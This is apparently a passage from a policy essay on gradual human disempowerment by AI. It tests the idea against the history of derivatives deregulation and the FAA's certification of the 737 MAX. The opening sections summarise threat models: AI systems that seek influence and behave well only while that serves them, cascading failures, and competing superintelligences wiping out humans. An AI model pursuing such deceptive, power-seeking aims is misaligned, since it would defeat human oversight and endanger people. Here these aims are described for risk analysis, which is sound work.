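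### Christiano's scenario and a smooth takeoff

Kulveit and colleagues were developing an older idea. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described how society might lose control slowly, "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, but these are often poor stand-ins for what people want. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might end up suppressing complaints. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which also pursues measurable goals. Many people sense that things are going wrong, but there may never be a moment when everybody agrees.

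Christiano also described a sudden ending. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that was the best way to gain it. Once society relied on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together, a war or a cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures. He thought it would be hard to withstand this without a large and expensive effort to reduce dependence on AI. He also thought that if companies are good at fixing small failures, people may not see a medium-sized one that would warn them before the catastrophe.

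In Christiano's scenario, the trouble starts because nobody has learned to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think solving that problem would not be enough, because an obedient AI can still take the job that gave its user bargaining power.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) makes a bleaker argument, even though it assumes that takeoff is smooth, many AI systems share power, and the first superintelligences are fairly kind to people. It predicts that most biological humans will still die or die out some 10 to 80 years later, unless somebody first builds extremely robust safeguards. Borrowing from the economist Robin Hanson, it reasons that AI systems will copy and modify themselves, and that those most eager to seize resources will leave the most successors. Even if the first generation leaves Earth alone, later ones may not,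 because competition favours systems that don't stay kind. The author is very unsure of all this and considers even 80 years unrealistically long. The argument depends heavily on AI systems failing to agree on limits to their own competition, and superintelligences might be good at reaching such agreements.

### The critics

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that people may lose their wages but doubts that everybody would lose power. Somebody would still own the companies and the chips. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. These owners would also still choose which books and films to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to make a deal.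 The notes' guess is that if AI reliably does what its developers intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that everybody loses, but it gives little reason to think regulators would stay independent. The notes themselves predict that economic power will become highly concentrated. A regulator that has to restrain a few dozen people who own nearly everything has lost its independence, whether or not those people still control their machines.

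The owners of AI systems may not control them for long. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz replies to a similar objection from the economist Tyler Cowen. He reads Cowen as assuming that humans control the AI they own. Mowshowitz expects owners who let their AI act without supervision to outcompete those who keep checking on it. The notes also attempt the best case for the other side, with about twenty leading AI companies and customers who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Their author found this case more convincing than expected.

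The notes also suggest leaving the problem for later, because a gradual loss gives people time to understand it and they will have powerful AI to help by then. That is reasonable if people keep their ability to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the gradual loss to damage that ability. For example, a parliament that notices in 2040 that it can no longer read its own laws would still need somebody who can rewrite them.

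In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that people in them slide towards disaster with little resistance. Jedlička thinks this is bad sociology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may organise better than the textile workers did. Responses will also differ between the European Union, China and the United States, which have very different laws and traditions. People may even react so strongly to the prospect of superintelligence that they redirect AI before superintelligence arrives, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

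This criticism is largely right about the scenarios, and the summer's open letter from AI company employees fits it well. In the worked example, *b* can therefore turn negative when enough people object. But the historical cases are less reassuring than they first appear. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects workers and firms that live off AI to band together to defend it, and he thinks a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He accepts that gradual disempowerment might proceed much as predicted for a long time before unrest broke out.

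A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023, but they could not do so at a studio that had used AI scripts for ten years. Protest is likely to achieve the most while AI is still a poor substitute for the protesters, but that is also when the harm is hardest to prove, so the public faces Collingridge's dilemma too.

### What depends on the years and what on the AI

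A shorter timeline avoids only losses that take years to build up. Many of the losses in *Gradual Disempowerment* instead begin as soon as AI can replace people. If machines can staff an army, the government needs fewer soldiers, whether that happens in 2029 or 2046. The same applies to competition between superintelligences. Those 10 to 80 years start at takeoff, so their number doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

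Speed may well make these losses worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could change faster than regulators can adapt, and that societies need time to develop resistance to new kinds of manipulation, as they slowly did with spam. *What failure looks like* also predicts that the problems it describes will be worse if progress is fast. Even "gradual" disempowerment may be quick. Mowshowitz reports Benjamin Todd's estimate of 5 to 10 years and thinks the Point of No Return could come sooner. A fast road would then bring much the same losses with less warning, so on this count the entrenchment argument gives no reason to prefer it.

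A slow takeoff would help more than a long timeline, but even a takeoff defined as slow can be quite fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Christiano's definition, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

Dependence, deskilling and the political influence of AI companies build up over time, and all three could increase greatly with AI hardly better than today's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how people might also start to lose cultural and economic influence at this stage. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less and less, important work will serve what people want less well, even though humans still do part of it.

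*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that keep moving money and experts from prevention to whichever crisis is most visible. In the simulation, human capacity falls beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and should not be treated as forecasts. The simulation also starts when AGI arrives, so its results are more relevant to a long takeoff than to a long wait before it.

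The real case against a longer road is the losses that build up before superintelligence, and their size depends on why the road is long. The worst case may be a deliberate slowdown in development while everyone keeps adopting existing models. Officials would learn less about future systems because nobody was building them, and their freedom to act would keep shrinking. In the worked example, halving the learning rate to 0.1 with *b* held at 0.1 lowers the peak from 0.38 to 0.25. A government that restrained development could avoid this by also limiting dependence on AI, for instance by requiring hospitals and benefits offices to keep a way of working without it.

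Nobody has measured *b* for AI, and the industry is too young for anyone to do it well. Older industries have had decades to weaken their regulators, whether or not they succeeded.

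## Financial derivatives: a regulator overruled before the crisis

American finance is a fairly clean test case. One regulator wanted to look into a growing market early, but more powerful officials stopped her, and ten years later that market was at the centre of a crash.

A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a bond price, an exchange rate or an interest rate. Some trade on public exchanges. Others are *over-the-counter*, meaning a bank negotiates them privately with a customer or another bank.

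A pension fund that owns a $10 million bond issued by a supermarket chain can protect itself against the chain's default by buying a *credit default swap*. The fund pays the seller, say, $100,000 a year, and if the chain defaults, the seller pays the fund $10 million. This is much like insurance, but the buyer doesn't have to own the bond, so ten hedge funds could each bet $10 million on the same default. Before 2008 nobody required the seller to keep money in reserve, either. The seller may also need cash long before any default, because if the chain starts losing money, the fund's contract becomes more valuable, and many contracts then require the seller to hand over collateral.

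The $10 million is the contract's *notional amount*. Statisticians usually measure the market by adding up notional amounts, which greatly overstates what people could lose. Most of the market is interest rate contracts, in which the two sides use the notional amount only to calculate interest and never pay it. *Gross market value*, the cost of replacing every contract at current prices, is a better guide to the risk. At the end of June 1998, the world's over-the-counter contracts had a notional amount of $72 trillion and a gross market value of $2.6 trillion, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in its *Central Bank Survey of Foreign Exchange and Derivatives Market Activity 1998* (1999).

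### Born's proposal

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the federal agency that oversees American futures exchanges. The law it enforced required futures to trade on those exchanges, and dealers feared that a court might apply this requirement to their private contracts. In 1993 the agency reassured them by exempting many of these contracts from nearly every part of the law except its rules against fraud and manipulation.

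The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and Derivatives* recounts the large losses that followed. Procter & Gamble lost heavily on contracts it had bought from Bankers Trust, and Orange County, California, went bankrupt after speculating in derivatives. Congress's auditors warned that the sudden failure of one large dealer could endanger the others, including banks whose deposits the government insured. Congress held hearings, but legislation failed after dealers lobbied intensely against it and Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve opposed it.

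Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, reopened the matter in April 1998 at a meeting of the government's senior financial officials. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* draws on an unknown note-taker's handwritten notes of that meeting. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin told Born that the financial community was "petrified", and threatened that if she asked for public comments, he would announce that her agency had no jurisdiction. Greenspan worried that the business would move to London. Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, had reportedly telephoned Born. According to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, he said that 13 bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead.

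Born went ahead on May 7 with a "concept release" asking the public whether the rules should change. The release, the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, stated that it changed no contract's legal status and that every existing exemption still applied. The same day, Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued a joint statement of "grave concerns". The Treasury then drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from making rules. Born (1998) opposed the bill before the Senate in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*.

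### The warning of September 1998

That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. It had enormous derivatives positions and little capital of its own, and neither federal regulators nor its main trading partners had known how large those positions were. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of big dealers to put $3.6 billion into the fund. Greenspan told Congress that a default could have caused large losses even for people who had never dealt with LTCM.

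The argument that time allows preparation depends on warnings like this one. It came four months after Born asked her questions, showed the danger she had in mind, and did little lasting damage. Weeks later, in October, Congress barred the CFTC from acting on these contracts for six months. The industry hadn't changed its mind either, and the Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a comment letter dated October 13, opens with the dealers' disagreement. The market grew by 11% in the second half of the year, to $80 trillion, according to BIS's *The global OTC derivatives market at end-December 1998* (1999).

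Born left in June 1999. That November, a working group that included Summers, Greenspan and Levitt recommended excluding many derivatives from the CFTC's oversight, and in December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The act barred both the CFTC and the SEC from regulating most over-the-counter derivatives, though the SEC could still pursue fraud in contracts based on securities. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts illegal. The market then stood at $95.2 trillion.

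The Act changed day-to-day supervision less than this suggests, because the CFTC had been exempting many of these contracts since 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* describes the law as having "codified the unregulated status of certain derivatives". An agency can withdraw its own exemption, but after 2000 a worried regulator would have needed a new Act of Congress to regulate them.

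### AIG and the cost of failure

Over the next seven and a half years the market grew sevenfold. BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the first half of 2008* (2008) put it at $683.7 trillion at the end of June 2008, with a gross market value of $20.4 trillion. The amount of credit default swaps outstanding had grown very fast for several years, but fell by 1% in the first half of 2008.

AIG, the largest American insurance company, sold these swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. It took on about half a trillion dollars of credit risk without having to post any collateral at the start. Many of the swaps covered bundles of risky mortgages, and as those lost value from 2007 onwards, the buyers demanded collateral. A downgrade of AIG's credit rating would let them demand more. *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by the congressional auditors at GAO, records that the Federal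 Reserve approved emergency lending to AIG in September 2008. AIG's swap counterparties received $62.1 billion, according to a House Oversight Committee briefing (2012).

Tighter rules on derivatives would not have prevented AIG's losses from securities lending. The company had lent out securities and invested the proceeds badly, and it lost a similar amount this way as it did on swaps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reproduces an August 2008 list of AIG's six main weaknesses, which puts the securities-lending losses first.

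Banks' reliance on derivatives made restricting them costly well before 2008. If a court had decided that a swap was a future, and so belonged on an exchange, the party losing money on it might have been able to avoid paying. Rubin could therefore complain of uncertainty over "trillions of dollars of transactions" even though Born had only asked questions. Each new contract added to the money at risk. International rules also let banks hold less capital against their trading if they hedged the risk with derivatives, so a bank that lost its hedges might have had to raise money or shrink its business. Ordinary companies used derivatives too, for instance to turn a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one.

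The same reliance made a dealer's failure costly. If AIG stopped paying, a bank that had bought protection from it would suddenly face all the losses it thought it had passed on. Most American dealing went through five large banks, so their troubles could spread quickly. The crash also increased what counterparties owed each other. BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2008* (2009) reported that the market had shrunk by 13.4% to $592 trillion, its first fall since the statistics began, while gross market value had risen by two-thirds to $33.9 trillion. By then the government had to choose between paying AIG's debts and risking the failure of its counterparties. Ten years earlier, a group of dealers had been able to contain the damage from LTCM with their own money.

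### Market power or sincere belief?

The erosion reading of this history is that the market grew until nobody could restrain it. Rubin's testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission supports that reading. He said that he had not been opposed to regulating derivatives, but that the financial industry's opposition was "insurmountable". The notes from April 1998 partly support his account, since they record him telling Born that he didn't disagree with the substance of her plan. Levitt told the commission that lobbyists who heard of a proposed rule would complain to members of the relevant congressional committee, who would then "harass" the SEC.

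Greenspan, on the other hand, seems to have believed what he said. For years he repeated that, apart from ordinary supervision of the dealers, regulating contracts "privately negotiated by professionals is unnecessary". Some of the law's supporters thought it would make finance safer. The House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *Commodity Futures Modernization and Financial Contract Netting Improvement Act of 2000* (2000), a report on an earlier version of the bill, lists reducing systemic risk as one of the bill's aims. Born thought that some of her opponents were free-market purists and that others wanted to keep the big banks happy.

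Some people in the White House doubted the official view at the time, but their doubts made no difference. Sarah Rosen, an economic adviser, read the Treasury's draft testimony in 1998 and wrote that it "sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation". She also recalled Greenspan's remark that nobody had yet tested these contracts in a falling market.

Motives are hard to establish from memoirs and testimony, especially when the witnesses have reputations to protect. The failed legislation of the mid-1990s is better evidence, because the same combination of dealers' lobbying and Greenspan's opposition defeated it when the market was smaller. By the time Born took up the question, the dealers were already ahead in Callander's race between what a regulator learns and the power its industry gains. The CFTC had probably never been strong enough to win this fight alone, so her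 defeat doesn't show that the market's growth weakened a once-strong regulator.

The delay did make the consequences of that weakness much worse. Credit default swaps were a small part of the market in the 1990s, and a general rule requiring sellers to post collateral might have covered them before they became large. But it was unclear who had authority over them. New York's insurance department decided in 2000 that swaps bought by people who didn't own the underlying debt were not insurance, and the CFTC and the SEC could have argued for years over who regulated the rest.

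Members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed about how much this mattered. The majority called the 2000 Act a "key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Born was a member of the Commission, so she helped judge a dispute in which she had been involved. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas dissented. Their *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey, 2011) objects to accounts that blame the crisis on a single cause, whether unregulated derivatives, housing policy or the political influence of finance. Peter Wallison, dissenting separately, blamed the government's housing policy.

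The dissenters are right that bad mortgages would have caused heavy losses even without derivatives. The majority's narrower finding, that derivatives magnified those losses, is easier to defend. Whichever side is right about what caused the crash, by 2008 no regulator could require AIG to hold collateral against its swaps, and the officials who had to deal with its collapse could not tell who else would fail with it.

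### Authority regained

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after AIG's rescue. BIS's *Triennial and semiannual surveys on positions in global over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives markets* (2010) put the market at $583 trillion, about six times its size when Congress deregulated it. The law's passage shows that size alone does not make an industry impossible to regulate.

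The Act gave the SEC authority over most swaps based on securities and the CFTC authority over the others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. It also required many swaps to go through a *clearing house*, a firm that stands between buyer and seller. In the supermarket example, the pension fund would buy its protection from the clearing house, which would buy the same protection from the original seller. The clearing house collects collateral from both sides and adjusts the amount daily, so a seller can't build up a position like AIG's without putting up money along the way. Some of the danger moves to the clearing house, which has to be able to survive the failure of a large member.

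Clearing has become much more common since then. Dealers held 26% of outstanding credit default swaps with clearing houses at the end of 2013, according to BIS figures reported by Third World Network. That share had reached 54% by the middle of 2018, according to Finadium's *BIS says notional of OTC derivatives increases to $595 trillion*. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), a report by the derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, gives shares of 70.2% for credit default swaps and 78.8% for interest rate contracts at the end of 2025. These last two figures somewhat overstate clearing, because one trade between two dealers becomes two contracts once a clearing house steps in. ISDA's corrected minimum estimates are 54.0% for credit default swaps and 64.9% for interest rate contracts.

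The market for credit default swaps also shrank. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter, 2025) reports that by 2016 outstanding credit derivatives were less than a sixth of their peak. It attributes the fall partly to the reforms and partly to investors discovering how risky the contracts were. Most currency derivatives still don't go through clearing houses.

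None of this made finance less reliant on derivatives. The whole market reached $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025, well above its 2008 level. The technology was at least as entrenched as before, but regulators regained authority over it by changing how people traded swaps, without requiring anyone to give them up.

This is the best evidence in the case against the erosion argument, but the correction came only after a disaster that the country could survive. Congress had responded to a far smaller warning in 1998 by restricting the regulator instead of the market, and it reversed that decision only after a worldwide crash.

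### The four questions in 1998 and 2008

Regulators had some of the knowledge they needed in 1998. Born's agency had identified the danger, but the first regular BIS statistics on the market came out only that December. Her critics in Congress also had a point that the CFTC, which grew out of farm commodities, knew less about finance than the other regulators. By 2008 the totals were much better, and BIS had been publishing figures on credit default swaps since 2004. But the totals didn't show which banks would lose money if AIG failed, which officials needed to know that September.

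The CFTC had legal authority to act in 1998, though this was disputed. The best evidence for that authority is that Born's opponents asked Congress to suspend it. By 2008 the CFTC had lost it, and the 2000 Act also prevented state insurance regulators from regulating AIG's swaps. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision did oversee AIG, but the Inquiry Commission considered it weak and thought AIG had chosen it for that reason.

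The CFTC was legally independent in 1998, but the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the industry and Congress all opposed it. Nothing suggests regulators had become more independent by the summer of 2008. That changed only when the crash turned the public against the banks.

Clearing was a tolerable substitute for existing practice in 1998. Futures exchanges had long used clearing houses, and dealers could have kept their swaps while posting collateral in much the same way. The 2000 Act allowed clearing but did not require it. Clearing was still just as good an idea in September 2008, but nobody could move AIG's contracts into a clearing house over a weekend, so the only alternative to a rescue was default.

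Regulators were therefore in a worse position in 2008 than in 1998. Congress had taken away their authority in a single vote, which could have gone the other way. They lost the substitute for that authority more gradually, as dealers wrote ten more years of contracts without the safeguards that would have made a failure bearable.

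## Aircraft certification: a regulator that relied on the firm it regulated

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airliner is safe enough to fly in the United States. Unlike the CFTC, which lost its authority over derivatives through an act of Congress, the FAA kept all of its authority, and by 2018 American air travel was extraordinarily safe. But the FAA had come to rely on manufacturers' employees for most of its checking, and in 2017 it approved an aircraft with a flaw that contributed to the deaths of 346 people.

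### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A manufacturer needs a *type certificate*, the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on certification plans for showing that each system meets the safety rules. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and analyses, and someone examines the results and decides whether the system complies. Every aircraft built also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design.

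A manufacturer that updates an old design can ask for an amended type certificate. The review then covers only the changes and the parts of the aircraft they affect. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, its twelfth update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

An employee of the manufacturer, acting on the FAA's behalf, often decides whether a system complies with regulations. Most of the world's aviation regulators use this practice, called *delegation*. The engineers who designed a fuel pump know more about it than any civil servant, and an agency that checked every part of every airliner itself would have to be far larger. In principle, the FAA delegates routine work and keeps anything new or critical to safety for its own engineers.

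### From individual designees to company-run units

Until 2005, the FAA appointed many of these designees individually. Most worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a former Boeing engineer who worked as a designee under both the old system and the new one. The engineer said that under the old system, designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

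In 2005 the FAA created a programme of company-run units called Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorised the company, and Boeing appointed and managed the people who did the FAA's work. Boeing managers stood between them and the FAA's experts, partly because the FAA wanted its experts to receive fewer questions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, describes the rules. Unit members with a concern first had to try to settle it inside the unit. They could contact the FAA's engineers only to understand a method the FAA had already documented, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation.

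The share of work the FAA delegated probably changed less than this relationship did. Congress's auditors reported in 1993 that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of certification activities. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, but they don't suggest that the share grew much in 25 years.

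The delegated share could still grow quickly within a single project, however. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The international team did not see the FAA widely delegating acceptance of such plans to other manufacturers.

In 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to supervise the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's unit. That is more than 60 Boeing delegates for every FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

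### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous model to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Airlines had spent decades building fleets and training pilots around the 737, so an aircraft that felt the same was cheaper for them to adopt.

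A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, measured this angle. When the angle became too steep, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots hardly ever perform. It required both a strong G-force and a steep angle, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. A false reading from one sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down in ordinary flight, and to push it down again after the pilots corrected the aircraft.

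Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had less power over the stabiliser and acted only once per activation. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### How the new design escaped review

In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to people outside the company. According to the minutes, if they stressed that MCAS was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." They decided to present it as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed.

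The heads of the MAX programme approved the more powerful version of MCAS on the morning of March 30, 2016. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

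The FAA's test pilots in Seattle did know about the redesign, having taken part in flights it affected, but they didn't tell other offices. The pilot training group and the office that oversaw Boeing learned of the change only after the first crash. Boeing later told the House committee that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions". That may be true, but the international team found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the wider role of MCAS. The team also found no safety analysis of MCAS beyond Revision C of its software requirements, although the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

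The FAA originally kept responsibility for reviewing two safety documents that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, and certified the aircraft on March 8.

Boeing employees had come close to finding the fault. In a November 2012 simulator test, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test but did not report it, because no rule required them to. In December 2015, another of these employees asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern.

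### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't mention this step in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

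In November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. In December its own risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced an Ethiopian Airlines MAX into a dive six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after aviation authorities around the world had done so.

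*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concludes that the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process. Even so, the audit found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

### Skill, pressure and staff

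Accounts of the 737 MAX often conflate three explanations: the FAA had lost technical skill, its delegates were under commercial pressure, and the agency had too few staff. Each calls for a different remedy, so it matters how much evidence supports each one.

The evidence that the FAA lost skill is limited. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had limited experience, and that the FAA had very few experts on how people interact with machines. But this describes the FAA in 2019, and nobody has produced a comparable count from an earlier year, such as 1995, to show a decline. FAA engineers also spotted dangers when they had the chance. During the FAA's review of Boeing's 787, one of them proposed putting its lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers left the decision to Boeing's unit, which chose not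 to use one. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and made Boeing add the container.

The international team believed that the design of MCAS would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. That assumes the FAA still had engineers who could have recognised the problem, but the team also suspected that the FAA's engineers lacked insight into the MAX because they had done so little of the work. A regulator can deskill its own staff this way. An engineer who spends years auditing a company's paperwork may lose the ability to judge a flight control system, much as pilots may lose manual skills if the autopilot does most of the flying.

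The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two leaders of the MAX programme knew of the survey but told investigators that pressure was not a significant problem. The records on MCAS mostly show colleagues reassuring each other and taking a narrow view of what they had to report, and don't show managers ordering delegates to keep quiet. But the 2013 minutes show a clear commercial motive for making MCAS look unimportant.

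Boeing's interests also influenced managers inside the FAA. In February 2019, the FAA office overseeing Boeing refused to let the company remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented.

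The FAA was short of staff. The office overseeing Boeing had two technical specialists for each of the company's aircraft programmes, and the Inspector General found in 2015 that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many people such oversight needed. The shortage helps to explain why the FAA let Boeing's managers screen its delegates' questions. But more engineers might still have missed MCAS. The FAA's specialists wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, and none was about MCAS, because Boeing had presented it as a minor addition.

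Commercial pressure and a lack of staff explain more of the MCAS case than lost skill does. Boeing had a reason to make the system look minor, and the FAA had too few people close enough to the work to find out that it wasn't.

Much of this evidence comes from the House committee's Democratic staff, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan". But the international team and the Inspector General independently reached similar conclusions about how little the FAA understood.

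### Was the FAA stronger before?

The accident record is the best reason to doubt that the FAA had become weaker. In August 2018, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, over roughly 90 million flights. The international team put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The FAA was delegating most certification work during this period, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

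The safety record is a slow and indirect measure of certification, though. Airliners fly for decades, so most of those flying in 2018 had designs the FAA had approved long before. Air traffic control, maintenance and pilot training also affect the accident rate. Problems with certification would show up first in newer aircraft, and the FAA had to ground two that Boeing developed under the company-run system, the 787 and the 737 MAX. The House committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

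The FAA's two reviews of the 737's rudder cable allow a more direct comparison. If an engine bursts, fragments can cut the cable, which controls the rudder. In 1997, while reviewing the previous generation of the 737, the FAA accepted the cable's design but warned Boeing that new engines would require another look. The MAX had new engines, and 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot at the FAA concluded that the design did not meet the rules, but more senior managers accepted it.

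The FAA's engineers could evidently still find the problem, but their managers had become more willing to overrule them, or at least had less excuse for doing so. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who sat on the board that reviewed the dispute, told Congress that managers in earlier years had worked with manufacturers to correct such faults. But Boeing also kept its cable in 1997, so the contrast is smaller than Collins described.

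### How the FAA took back control

The FAA kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months. It required Boeing to correct MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its excessive power over the stabiliser, all listed as faults in FAA (2022). It also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. Even then, the FAA was not fully independent of Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

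In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA has to approve the people a manufacturer picks for its unit, and has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating review of a critical design feature. These rules would have made MCAS much harder to overlook.

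The law had less effect on Boeing's factories. Two months after it passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel during a repair, and the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The FAA grounded similar aircraft, sent more inspectors into the factories and capped MAX production at 38 a month. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, admitted that the agency had been "too hands off", with too many paperwork audits and too few inspections.

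A panel of experts set up under the 2020 law reported the following month. Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect members from interference, but the panel found that managers could still punish them through their pay or their place in the order of lay-offs.

The FAA has since restored part of Boeing's authority to approve finished aircraft. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. In October it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month.

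### The FAA and the four questions

In March 2017, the FAA had some of the knowledge it needed, but it was split among different people. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had changed, its engineers could probably have seen why the change was dangerous, and Boeing's delegates knew how slowly a pilot might react. The company-run system made it harder for them to put these facts together. The FAA had probably become less able to combine such knowledge, since before 2005 more of its delegates could speak to it directly. After the first crash, the FAA no longer had the excuse of scattered knowledge, because its own analysis predicted more crashes.

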